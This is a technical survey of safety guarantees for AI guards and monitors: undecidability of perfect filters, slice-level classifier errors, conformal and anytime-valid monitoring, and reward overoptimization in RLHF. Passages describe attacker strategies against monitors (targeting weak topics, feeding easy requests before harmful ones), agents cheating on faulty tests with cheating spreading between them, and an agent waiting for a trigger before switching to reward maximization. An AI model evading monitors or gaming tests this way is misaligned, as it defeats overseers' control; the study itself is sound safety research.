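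A perfect guard exists exactly when an algorithm can decide the policy, since either could serve as the other. Some natural policies are undecidable. Suppose the policy forbids programs that ever delete a user's files. For any program $e$, we can write a new program that first runs $e$ in simulation and then deletes the files. The new program violates the policy exactly when $e$ finishes. A perfect guard could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

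If a policy is undecidable, every guard misclassifies infinitely many outputs. A guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many harmless outputs. Amer and colleagues note that these may include warnings and remedies people need.

The theorem doesn't rule out perfect guards in every setting. Real models have a maximum output length and therefore finitely many possible outputs, so a perfect guard exists in principle, though the proof doesn't show how to build it or what resources it would need. A guard can also check outputs of any length for banned phrases, and a monitor can enforce a rule about actions if it can see each action and stop it. No guard can tell from the text of every program whether it will delete the files, but a monitor that intercepts the delete command can prevent every deletion without stopping any harmless program. This works only if the action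 itself is harmful. A monitor that has to decide whether an email is fraudulent before it goes out has the same problem as a guard.

A guard that makes infinitely many errors can also have a tiny error rate, because nearly all of the errors may be on outputs that the model almost never produces. Amer and colleagues show that, for any distribution of outputs and any target rate above zero, some guard blocks every forbidden output and blocks permitted ones at a rate below the target. They recommend specifying a tolerated error rate for any rule defined by meaning or effect, given a particular pattern of use and kind of adversary. PAC certificates can supply such a rate for the pattern of use, but the adversary needs separate treatment. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker who gets past the guard half the time, a billion uses include 50,000 successful attacks, however low the error rate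 on ordinary traffic.

### A 5% average and a 90% slice

Suppose a safety classifier checks a million responses and has an error rate of exactly 5%. One response in a hundred concerns dangerous chemistry, and the classifier misclassifies 90% of those.

| | Responses | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous chemistry | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| Everything else | 990,000 | 41,000 | 4.1% |
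| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 5% |

A guard that was wrong 5% of the time on every topic would receive the same certificate. An overall error rate of $E$ allows an error rate of up to $E/s$ on a slice that makes up a share $s$ of the traffic. A 5% certificate therefore guarantees nothing about any slice smaller than 5% of the traffic. To guarantee an error rate below 10% on a 1% slice from the average alone, the developer would have to certify an average error rate below 0.1%.

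The most important slice of the data is often the harmful responses. If 1% of a product's responses are harmful, a guard that passes everything has an error rate of only 1%, lower than any certified or measured rate in the table of guard models. Benchmarks built around harmful requests avoid this problem, but their error rates reflect the benchmark's mix of cases, not the product's. A developer should at least certify separately the share of harmful responses that the guard misses and the share of harmless ones that it blocks.

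An evaluator can do the same for any slice they think to name. Twenty labelled responses about dangerous chemistry would be enough to reveal a 90% error rate on that topic. A random sample of 10,000 responses would contain about 100 on dangerous chemistry, so the evaluator may already have the evidence, hidden in the overall average. With 1,000 examples from each of ten slices, Hoeffding's inequality bounds all ten error rates to within about 5 percentage points at 95% confidence.

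A certified average is therefore real assurance for a filter that handles familiar traffic and whose individual errors do little harm, such as one that decides which customer messages a person reads first. It gives much less assurance when a few errors could cause most of the damage, since those errors may all fall on one type of input. Attackers also look for such weaknesses, and one who discovers that the guard fails on chemistry will ask only about chemistry. The guard will then err on 90% of that attacker's requests instead of 5%.

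Slices can be too narrow to name in advance. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to attack the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They used extreme value statistics to predict the average and worst risk on untested requests, and reported that the predictions were accurate. These forecasts apply to requests similar to the tested ones and carry no guarantee for the wording an attacker will find.

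## Guarantees when conditions change after release

If an attacker finds that a guard fails on chemistry and sends it more chemistry requests, a certificate computed on the earlier traffic no longer applies. Theorists call a process non-stationary if the source of the data or rewards changes over time. Some guarantees still hold under such change, but they assume a limit on how much changes, bound only a long-run average, or require someone to keep checking outcomes.

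### A comparison policy that changes

The usual bandit regret compares the player with the single best arm over the whole period, but that arm may perform poorly when conditions change. Suppose a company picks one of two filters for each of a million requests. For the first half million, filter A judges every request correctly and filter B judges none correctly. Then attackers learn to defeat A, and the filters' accuracies reverse. Either filter, used throughout, is right 500,000 times. A company that always uses A therefore has zero regret, although switching to B at the halfway point would have given a million correct judgements.

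Static regret compares an algorithm with one fixed policy, while dynamic regret compares it with a policy that takes the best action at every step. No algorithm can keep up with unlimited change, so *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) sets a variation budget $V$. The largest change in any arm's average reward at each step, added up over all $T$ steps, can be at most $V$. The swap of the two filters uses a budget of 1, and so does a slow decline of 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps.

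Their algorithm runs Exp3 for a batch of $\Delta$ steps, then discards what it has learned and starts again. Ignoring constants and the number of arms, Exp3 loses about $\sqrt{\Delta}$ in each of the $T/\Delta$ batches compared with the best fixed arm for that batch. Changes within batches cost about $V\Delta$ more in total. Short batches waste effort on relearning, and long ones rely on outdated information. The two losses balance when $\Delta = (T/V)^{2/3}$, which gives

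$$\text{dynamic regret} \;\sim\; V^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

With a million steps and $V=1$, the batches last 10,000 steps and regret is about 10,000, ten times the square-root rate for unchanging rewards. With $V=1{,}000$, regret is about 100,000. As $V$ approaches $T$, the bound approaches a million, the maximum possible regret, and so guarantees nothing.

No algorithm can improve on this rate. With $V=1$, an adversary can divide the million steps into 100 batches and, in each batch, make one randomly chosen arm better by 0.01. A gap of 0.01 is about the smallest that 10,000 noisy observations can reveal, so the player loses on the order of 100 units per batch and 10,000 in all.

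The right batch length depends on the budget $V$, which the designer has to know in advance. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, proves that not knowing the budget hurts performance even when rewards contain no noise, because the player must keep rechecking arms that looked worse in case one has improved. A single policy meant for all budgets does worse, for at least one budget, than a policy designed for that budget, by a factor of order $(T/K)^{1/4}$, where $K$ is the number of arms. With two arms and a million steps, $(T/K)^{1/4}$ is about 27.

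### A threshold set before release

A released filter often doesn't learn. Its developer chooses a threshold once, using labelled examples. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) describes a way to choose this threshold with a guarantee.

Suppose a guard gives each response a harm score, and the product withholds responses that score above a cutoff. Every harmful response that gets through counts as a loss of 1, and everything else counts as 0. The developer labels $n$ responses and picks the most permissive cutoff for which

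$$\frac{\text{total loss on the } n \text{ responses} + 1}{n+1} \;\le\; \alpha$$

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the next response being harmful and getting through. With 999 labelled responses and a target $\alpha$ of 5%, the cutoff may let through at most 49 harmful ones.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the expected loss on the next response is then at most $\alpha$ under two main conditions. First, a stricter cutoff must never increase the loss, which is true here. Second, the responses must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so the new response is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than i.i.d., but it fails as soon as later traffic differs from earlier traffic.

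The guarantee also holds only on average over all prompts. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) shows that a single threshold can miss its target on hard prompts and be looser than necessary on easy ones. The paper's method varies the threshold with features of the prompt, but it still assumes exchangeability.

Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, measured what can happen when exchangeability fails. Six open language models classified network traffic as normal or as a type of attack. Each model gave a set of labels meant to include the true one at least 90% of the time. When models calibrated on one dataset were run on real traffic from another, the sets missed the true label 100% of the time in all 12 combinations, even where the model's first guess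 was right in 78% of cases. Almost every set was empty because no label's score met the threshold set during calibration. An operator could have noticed the empty sets without knowing any true labels.

### Adjusting the threshold in use

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced, keeps moving the threshold after release. At step $t$ the algorithm outputs a set of answers built for a miss rate of $\alpha_t$. It then learns the true answer, records $\text{err}_t = 1$ if the set missed it and 0 if not, and updates

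$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

where $\alpha$ is the target and $\gamma$ the step size. A miss makes the next set larger, and a hit makes it slightly smaller. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer and cannot miss. If it rises above 1, the set is empty and must miss. Since $\alpha_t$ can't go far beyond either limit, the surplus of misses can't keep growing. If the target is at most 50% and $\alpha_t$ starts at the target, then after $T$ steps

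$$\big|\,\text{number of misses} - \alpha T\,\big| \;\le\; \frac{1-\alpha}{\gamma} + 1$$

This guarantee holds for any sequence of data, including one that an adversary chooses. Gibbs and Candès used a target of 10% and a step size of 0.005 to predict the daily volatility of share prices. For Fannie Mae, a fixed threshold failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed close to its target over two-year windows.

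With the paper's settings, the right-hand side of the bound is 181 misses. After 1,000 predictions, the bound still allows a miss rate of 28%, and it comes within one percentage point of the target only after about 18,000 predictions.

The misses can also come in a row. Each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045 and each hit raises it by 0.0005, so from the starting value of 0.1 the algorithm can miss 23 times in a row before its sets include every possible outcome. A long spell of easy cases allows a longer run of misses. After 1,800 consecutive hits, $\alpha_t$ has risen to 1, and the next 223 predictions can all miss. The miss rate over these 2,023 predictions is still only 11%. Someone who forecasts share prices may accept that, but if a safety filter used the same rule, an attacker could send easy requests for a while and then get a long series of harmful ones through.

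Gibbs and Candès also prove results about individual steps. However, their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), calls the assumptions behind much of that theory "clearly problematic", because the model and its calibration should use the latest data when the distribution shifts. The update rule also needs the true outcome after every prediction. For stock market predictions, this is available the next day, but chatbot users rarely report whether an answer was harmful.

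### The cost of abstaining

A system can meet an overall error target by withholding most of its answers, because a withheld answer counts as zero loss. If it withholds 80% of its answers and has an overall loss of 5%, a quarter of the answers it gives are wrong. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) therefore studies the error rate among only the answers the system gives.

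Let $\mu$ be the error rate if the system answered everything, and suppose it abstains on a share $a$ of inputs. To meet the target, errors among the answers it gives can make up at most $\alpha(1-a)$ of all inputs. The withheld answers can account for at most $a$. So $\mu \le \alpha(1-a)+a$, which rearranges to

$$a \;\ge\; \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

Kotte tested six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The largest had an error rate of 24% when it extracted names from news articles, so it must abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs to reach a target error rate of 10% on the rest. On questions that people had typed into Google, the models were wrong 80% of the time on average, which raises the minimum abstention rate to 78%. A system reaches the minimum only if its confidence scores perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. If the scores carry no information, it has to abstain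 on everything.

Kotte then calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, such as from news to social media. If the system had answered everything in these 16 tests, its error rate would have been between 40% and 84%. With fixed thresholds, the error rate among the answers given exceeded the 10% target in 14 of the 16. Adaptive conformal inference also missed the target in 14 with each of the seven step sizes tried. In the few successes, the system answered almost nothing. When conditions changed gradually, though, adaptation cut violations from 15 to 1 in 25 tests.

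Kotte also tried a monitor that withholds every answer until it can certify the error rate. It wrongly certified none of the 16 transfers, but only because it released no answers on them. On easier streams, it released 65% of one model's data extractions under a 10% error target, and 97% of the same model's name extractions under a very loose 40% target.

This monitor needs feedback on whether answers were right, including those that were withheld. Kotte proves that without feedback on withheld answers, no method can guarantee the target under arbitrary change. Unless a system never answers, an adversary can make its first released answer wrong, which makes the error rate among released answers 100%.

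An operator usually also wants the system to answer a minimum share of questions. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, study how much data it takes to certify both that share and the error rate when the mix of questions changes but the right answers do not. Their practical certificate made no errors in simulations, but it certified only 8 of 1,024 settings. A version given the exact change in the mix certified 583. The practical version certified nothing when they applied it to a real shift from Wikipedia questions to news questions.

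### Monitoring that is valid at any time

An ordinary confidence bound holds for a sample size chosen in advance. An operator who recomputes it every day and acts on the first good result has many chances to be wrong. An anytime-valid bound allows this repeated checking because, with high probability, it holds at all times simultaneously.

In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) build a monitor of this kind for organisations that keep training a model while they use it. Their example is an AI assistant that a hospital updates every week. Under a contract, at most 5% of released answers may fail an automatic check of dosages, drug conflicts and citations.

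The monitor considers 15 possible cutoffs for the model's confidence and runs an imaginary betting game for each, starting with a stake of 1. Each time the cutoff would release an answer, the monitor multiplies the stake by $1+\lambda\alpha$ if the answer passes the check and by $1-\lambda(1-\alpha)$ if it fails. It sets the size of the bet, $\lambda$, from earlier results. If the true failure rate is $\alpha$ or higher, the stake does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. A large stake is therefore evidence that the failure rate is below $\alpha$. The system uses the most permissive cutoff that has passed this test and withholds all answers until one has.

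With 15 cutoffs and $\delta=5\%$, the monitor divides the failure probability among the cutoffs, and each stake must reach 600. Under a 5% limit, each answer that passes raises the stake by about 0.28%, and one failure cancels about 20 passes. Even with no failures, certification takes about 2,300 checked answers, compared with about 105 under a 20% limit. Khosravi and Huo shorten the wait by starting the game on calibration data.

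Khosravi and Huo tested the monitor in 480 runs on data from eight benchmarks, and the failure rate never exceeded the limit. In their main comparison, with limits between 5% and 25%, the monitor released 53% of answers on average, while adaptive conformal inference exceeded the limit at some point in every run. The monitor also stayed within limits of 15% to 40% in 100 runs with models that kept training between rounds. When the test questions were put in adversarial orders, it again stayed within every limit, but it released no answers in 9 of 16 settings.

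The method requires a check on every answer, including those it withholds. This is easy if a short program can do the checking, but much harder if a doctor must review each answer. If the hospital checks only released answers, the monitor remains valid but can't move to a more permissive cutoff. The monitor also covers only the failures that the check detects.

The "anytime-valid" guarantee covers only some kinds of change, because its proof assumes that the model changes only between rounds and that a cutoff stays safe once it becomes safe. In the simplest version, a certificate is permanent, even if the model later declines. A second version cancels all certificates on a fixed schedule, after which the system typically needs 100 to 400 rounds to get new ones. This limits how long an outdated certificate can last, but the operator must choose a schedule faster than the decline.

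### Release changes the data

A released AI system causes some of the changes it then faces, whereas market volatility does not depend on who is forecasting it. Users give a model harder tasks when they find it handles simple ones well, and they reword requests that it blocks. Attackers keep the methods that work, and an attack that adapted to BarrierSteer succeeded far more often than the known attacks did. The hospital's weekly training changes both the assistant's answers and the confidence scores its cutoff depends on. No one can state a variation budget for these changes in advance, because they depend on how people respond to the system.

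Agents also change one another's inputs. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with about 20,000 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade special-casing the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

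Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each member's code and whether the automatic tests had accepted it. When the file showed an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted example raised cheating from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials.

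In a larger experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Not all of the cheating came from working in groups. In the first round, when the shared file was still empty, 33% of team members cheated, but Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone also cheated. The cheating didn't carry over to the networks' second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem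 with a faulty test, so the results don't show how often such a cascade would start in ordinary use.

An error rate measured on agents working alone need not hold for a group. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 agents individually and finds that 7% cheat. Hoeffding's inequality puts the true rate below 12% with 99% confidence. That bound is correct for agents working alone, yet the rate rises to 94%, with no change to the model's weights, when the inputs include a teammate's cheat that was accepted. Errors in a group are also not independent. If three agents each made mistakes 7% of the time independently, all three would err together in about one case in 3,000. If they read one another's work, all three could err together almost as often as a single agent errs.

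### Detection and withdrawal

A guarantee fixed at release would need a limit on what users, attackers and other agents will do. A developer can more easily promise to run a monitor with a known rate of false alarms and to withdraw the system when the alarm goes off. The monitor can use the betting game in reverse, so that the stake grows with each failure.

Suppose the tolerated failure rate is 5% and the true rate jumps to 20%. With a well-chosen bet, a test that starts at the time of the jump needs about 33 labelled outputs to raise an alarm, and its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. If the developer labels one output in a hundred, about 3,300 outputs pass before the alarm, about 660 of them failures. That delay is acceptable for a filter that sorts customer messages, but not for a system that can cause rare disasters. If the tolerated disaster rate is one in a million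 and the true rate rises to one in 100,000, the same kind of test needs about 330,000 labelled outputs to raise an alarm, and about three of those will be disasters.

Signs that need no labels, such as Li's empty sets, can give an earlier warning, though without a guaranteed error rate.

Withdrawal also has to undo the effects of a failure, and this was difficult in Vaid's teams. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the shared file cheated too. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Timing mattered more, because when an honest teammate had warned them, 20% of agents cheated if the file did not label the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it did. Vaid recommends running hidden tests before the system marks any work as accepted, and leaves open whether deleting a rejected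 cheat from the file would stop it from spreading.

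## Training against a learned reward

The data can also shift before release, because training changes what a model writes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to teach a language model to give answers that people like. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, to people's comparisons of answers. They then train the language model to get high scores. The reward model learned from one set of answers, but this training pushes the language model toward other answers that score higher.

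Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, describe RLHF as a bandit problem in which each whole answer is an arm. A reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ writes two answers $a$ and $b$ to a prompt, and a person picks the better one. The theory assumes that each answer has a true reward $r^*$ and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\Pr[a \text{ preferred to } b] = \frac{e^{r^*(a)}}{e^{r^*(a)}+e^{r^*(b)}}$$

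If the rewards are 1 and 0, people pick the better answer 73% of the time. The developer fits a reward function $\hat r$ that makes the observed choices as probable as possible, and then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\hat r(a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{\hat r(a)/\beta}$, then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this formula to fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Regret is calculated from the true reward, not the reward model's score.

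### A small error and a large regret

Developers measure a reward model's error on answers from the reference model, but regret depends on its error on answers from the model trained against it. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* lists a paper on this mismatch by Fluri and colleagues, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's average error on the reference model's answers, and suppose the reference model gives every possible answer with probability at least $p$. Then the error on any single answer is at most $\varepsilon/p$, and a policy that maximises $\hat r$ has regret at most $2\varepsilon/p$. A small enough average error therefore guarantees low regret. But for any fixed $\varepsilon$, the reward model can completely misjudge an answer whose probability is below $\varepsilon$, and the trained policy may then give that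 answer every time. A single 200-token answer can have a probability of around $10^{-20}$, so no achievable average error rules this out for a language model.

The following example adapts one by Huang and colleagues. A prompt has four possible answers, and the reward model confuses the two rare ones.

| Answer | Probability under reference model | True reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
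| Plain | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Irrelevant | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| Excellent | 0.5% | 1 | 0 |
| Fabricated | 0.5% | 0 | 1 |

The reward model scores 99% of the reference model's answers correctly and is off by 1 on the rest, so its average error is 1%. A policy that maximises the reward model's score always gives the fabricated answer. It earns a true reward of 0 where 1 was possible, which is the largest possible regret. The reference model averaged 0.255 without this training, so the training lowered the true reward.

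Too few comparisons can cause this mistake. Suppose the developer considers only two reward functions, the true one and the one in the last column. There is about a 13% chance that 100 comparisons include neither rare answer, in which case both functions fit the data equally well.

In real models, the misjudged answers are often less dramatic. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes repetitive, overly long or stylistically exaggerated outputs that score well but that people consider poor.

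### Coverage

Theorists measure how well the reference model's answers represent those of a policy $\pi$ by a coverage coefficient:

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\right]$$

A low value means good coverage. For a policy that always gives the same answer, $C^\pi$ is 1 divided by that answer's probability under the reference model. In the example it is 2 for the plain answer and 200 for each of the rare ones. If $\varepsilon^2$ now stands for the average squared error on the reference model's answers, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

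$$\text{average error on } \pi\text{'s answers} \;\le\; \sqrt{C^\pi\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\varepsilon^2 = 0.01$, the error is at most 0.14 for a policy that always gives the plain answer. For the fabricated answer, the bound is 1.4, which guarantees nothing because the error cannot exceed 1.

Every positive result in this area depends on some form of coverage, because the proof has to translate error on one set of answers into error on another. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that no algorithm can avoid this dependence. For any algorithm that relies on a reward model with mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$, and any coverage coefficient $C$ of at least 16 that some policy can reach, there are rewards for which the algorithm's regret is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$.

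An algorithm that uses the reward model's scores as they are needs data with good coverage of every policy that training might produce. A pessimistic algorithm, which lowers the scores of answers the data represent poorly, needs good coverage only of the policy it is meant to match. In the example, it can do about as well as the plain answer but not the excellent one, because nothing in the data distinguishes the excellent answer from the fabricated one.

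DPO is vulnerable because it fits a fixed set of comparisons and never scores new answers during training. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) advises against using it when those comparisons cover the possible answers poorly. The paper also reports a test in which GPT-4 judged DPO against PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains on the model's own new answers. PPO won 42% of the matchups and DPO won 30%, with the rest tied.

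Coverage matters even when the reward is correct, because training cannot reinforce an answer the model never tries. In one experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model taught the correct derivation in advance soon reached about 85% exact matches, while the unmodified base model stalled near 10%. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that training with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, can make a policy's coverage exponentially worse than the base model's. Learning then becomes exponentially slow, with or without a KL penalty.

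### What a KL penalty permits

A KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the change in an answer's probability. Raising the fabricated answer's probability from 0.5% to 100% gives a KL divergence of $\ln 200$, or 5.3 nats. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that always gives this answer scores 0.47 after the penalty, compared with 0.43 for one that always gives the plain answer.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the result depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. If such errors are rare enough ("light-tailed"), weakening the penalty leads to arbitrarily high true utility. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. Suppose the base model gives a certain answer with a probability of one in a billion, and the reward model mistakenly scores that answer at a million.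 A policy that gives it 1% of the time has a KL divergence from the base model of only about 0.15 nats, but the answer raises its average score by 10,000. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to be light-tailed, though they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

Even a tight KL limit may not keep a model close to human behaviour, because the reference model only imitates people. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, by Cohen, Bengio, Hutter and Russell, begins with a simple case. Suppose a trusted demonstrator never deletes a certain file, but an imitator trained on limited data gives deletion a probability of 0.1%. A policy identical to the imitator incurs no KL penalty, even though its KL divergence from the demonstrator is infinite.

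Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and favours those with short programs. For any event $E$ that has not yet happened and any hypothesis $\nu$, there is another hypothesis $\nu'$ that agrees with $\nu$ until $E$ and then predicts that the demonstrator will pursue near-maximal reward. The program for $\nu'$ is $\Delta$ bits longer, so $\nu'$ starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of $\nu$. As in Cohen and Hutter's proof, no data from before $E$ can lower this ratio.

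An agent can therefore wait for $E$ and then switch to nearly reward-maximising behaviour, with a total KL divergence of order $\Delta$ over its entire lifetime. If $\Delta$ is 20 bits, the divergence is about 14 nats. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem matters for safety if unsafe strategies are the easiest way to get near-maximal reward and the agent is capable enough to find them.

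The paper's experiment tests part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. One copy played a student, and the researchers trained a policy based on the same model to play a teacher. The teacher's reward was a small sentiment classifier's score of how positive the student's replies were. A specially designed network kept the teacher's total KL divergence from the base model within 10 or 20 nats over each 256-token conversation.

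The teachers learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, which made mutual silence a safe way to collect reward. The teacher used much of its KL budget on the first few empty replies. After that, the base model expected more silence, so continuing added very little KL divergence. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was about as common with 10 nats and more common with 20. Cohen and his co-authors doubt that even one in 22,000 ($e^{10}$) real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. They conclude that the policy was probably further from human behaviour than from the base model.

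When GPT-3.5 Turbo judged pairs of transcripts, it preferred the base model to the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 88.7%. The experiment shows that a policy can exploit an imitator's tendency to continue a simple pattern. The theorem also requires that reward-maximising behaviour is usually simple, which the experiment does not show.

### A pessimistic imitator

To address this, the paper replaces the Bayesian average with a minimum. The imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses, chosen by the same rule as in Bengio and colleagues' guardrail, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If three plausible hypotheses assign deletion probabilities of 10%, 1% and 0%, the imitator assigns it 0%.

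As with the guardrail, a low enough threshold $\alpha$ keeps the truth, here the real demonstrator $\mu$, in the set with high probability. The pessimistic imitator $\nu_\alpha$ then never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so for every policy $\pi$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$$

A policy within a KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the demonstrator, and it will never take an action that the demonstrator would never take.

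The lowest probabilities add up to less than 1 whenever the hypotheses disagree, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, it asks less and less often. The sum over all time of the cube of the probability of asking is finite.

This repair requires the true demonstrator to be among the hypotheses, and nobody has a practical way to compute the minimum for a large network. An ensemble of models might approximate the minimum, but the paper cautions against relying on one where mistakes could be catastrophic without strong evidence that it includes all the important possibilities.

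### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues found a form of pessimism that developers can apply to an ordinary network. They add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty. This divergence equals $(C^\pi-1)/2$, so the added term penalises poor coverage directly. With rewards between 0 and 1, a KL penalty alone lets training multiply an answer's probability by up to about $e^{1/\beta}$, while the combined penalty limits the factor to about $1+1/\beta$. For $\beta=0.05$, the limit is about 500 million with the KL penalty alone and about 21 with the combined penalty.

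The χPO algorithm changes one line of DPO. It replaces $\log z$ with $z+\log z$, where $z$ is the ratio of the trained model's probability for an answer to the reference model's. It also limits extreme values. The next table shows the policies that the two penalties produce in the four-answer example.

| $\beta$ | Fabricated answers, KL only | True reward, KL only | Fabricated answers, combined penalty | True reward, combined penalty |
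|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.42 | 2% | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.20 | 3% | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 0.00 | 5% | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.00 | 24% | 0.38 |

A KL penalty of the right strength does reasonably well here, but the combined penalty works over a much wider range of strengths. Huang and colleagues also construct a more complicated example in which no strength of KL penalty works well.

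Their theorem assumes that the class of policies $\Pi$ includes the best policy under the combined penalty. Given $n$ comparisons and a well-chosen $\beta$, χPO's regret against any policy $\pi^*$ is then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant,

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $R\ge1$ is the range of the rewards and $V\ge R$ bounds the differences between the rewards that the policies imply. The formula contains only the coverage of $\pi^*$, so poor coverage of other policies does no harm. But a model with a billion 16-bit parameters has a $\ln|\Pi|$ of about 11 billion. Even with $R=V=1$, a coverage coefficient of 2 and a constant of 1, the bound is vacuous with fewer than about a trillion comparisons.

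The evidence that χPO helps real models therefore comes from experiments. Huang and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4o to compare its summaries with baseline ones. The table shows how often each method's summaries won.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
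| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row uses a standard setting for DPO, and the difference between DPO and χPO there is not significant. χPO's advantage is that it still works when a developer trains for too long or sets the penalty too low.

### Choosing among many answers

Developers can also use a reward model without training the language model further. In Best-of-N sampling, the language model writes $N$ answers and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. In the four-answer example, the system returns the fabricated answer about 5% of the time with ten samples and more than 99% of the time with 1,000.

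The 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues bounds the regret of Best-of-N, up to a constant, by

$$\frac{R\,C^{\pi^*}\ln(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error of the reward model. More samples make it likelier that a good answer is available, which lowers the first term, but they also give the reward model more chances to be wrong. With $R=1$, $C^{\pi^*}=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the best choice is a few hundred samples, for a bound of roughly 0.3. At 10,000 samples the bound is vacuous.

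Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, applies the chi-squared penalty while choosing an answer:

1. Draw $N$ answers and score them.
2. Find the number $\lambda$ for which the weights $\max\{0,(\hat r-\lambda)/\beta\}$ average 1.
3. Draw answers again, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

With a suitable $\beta$, the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\varepsilon^2}$, which matches, up to a constant, the lower bound that holds for every algorithm. For the same example, the theorem's three terms sum to about 0.09, though the method needs around 3,000 samples. Drawing more samples cannot raise the regret above the bound.

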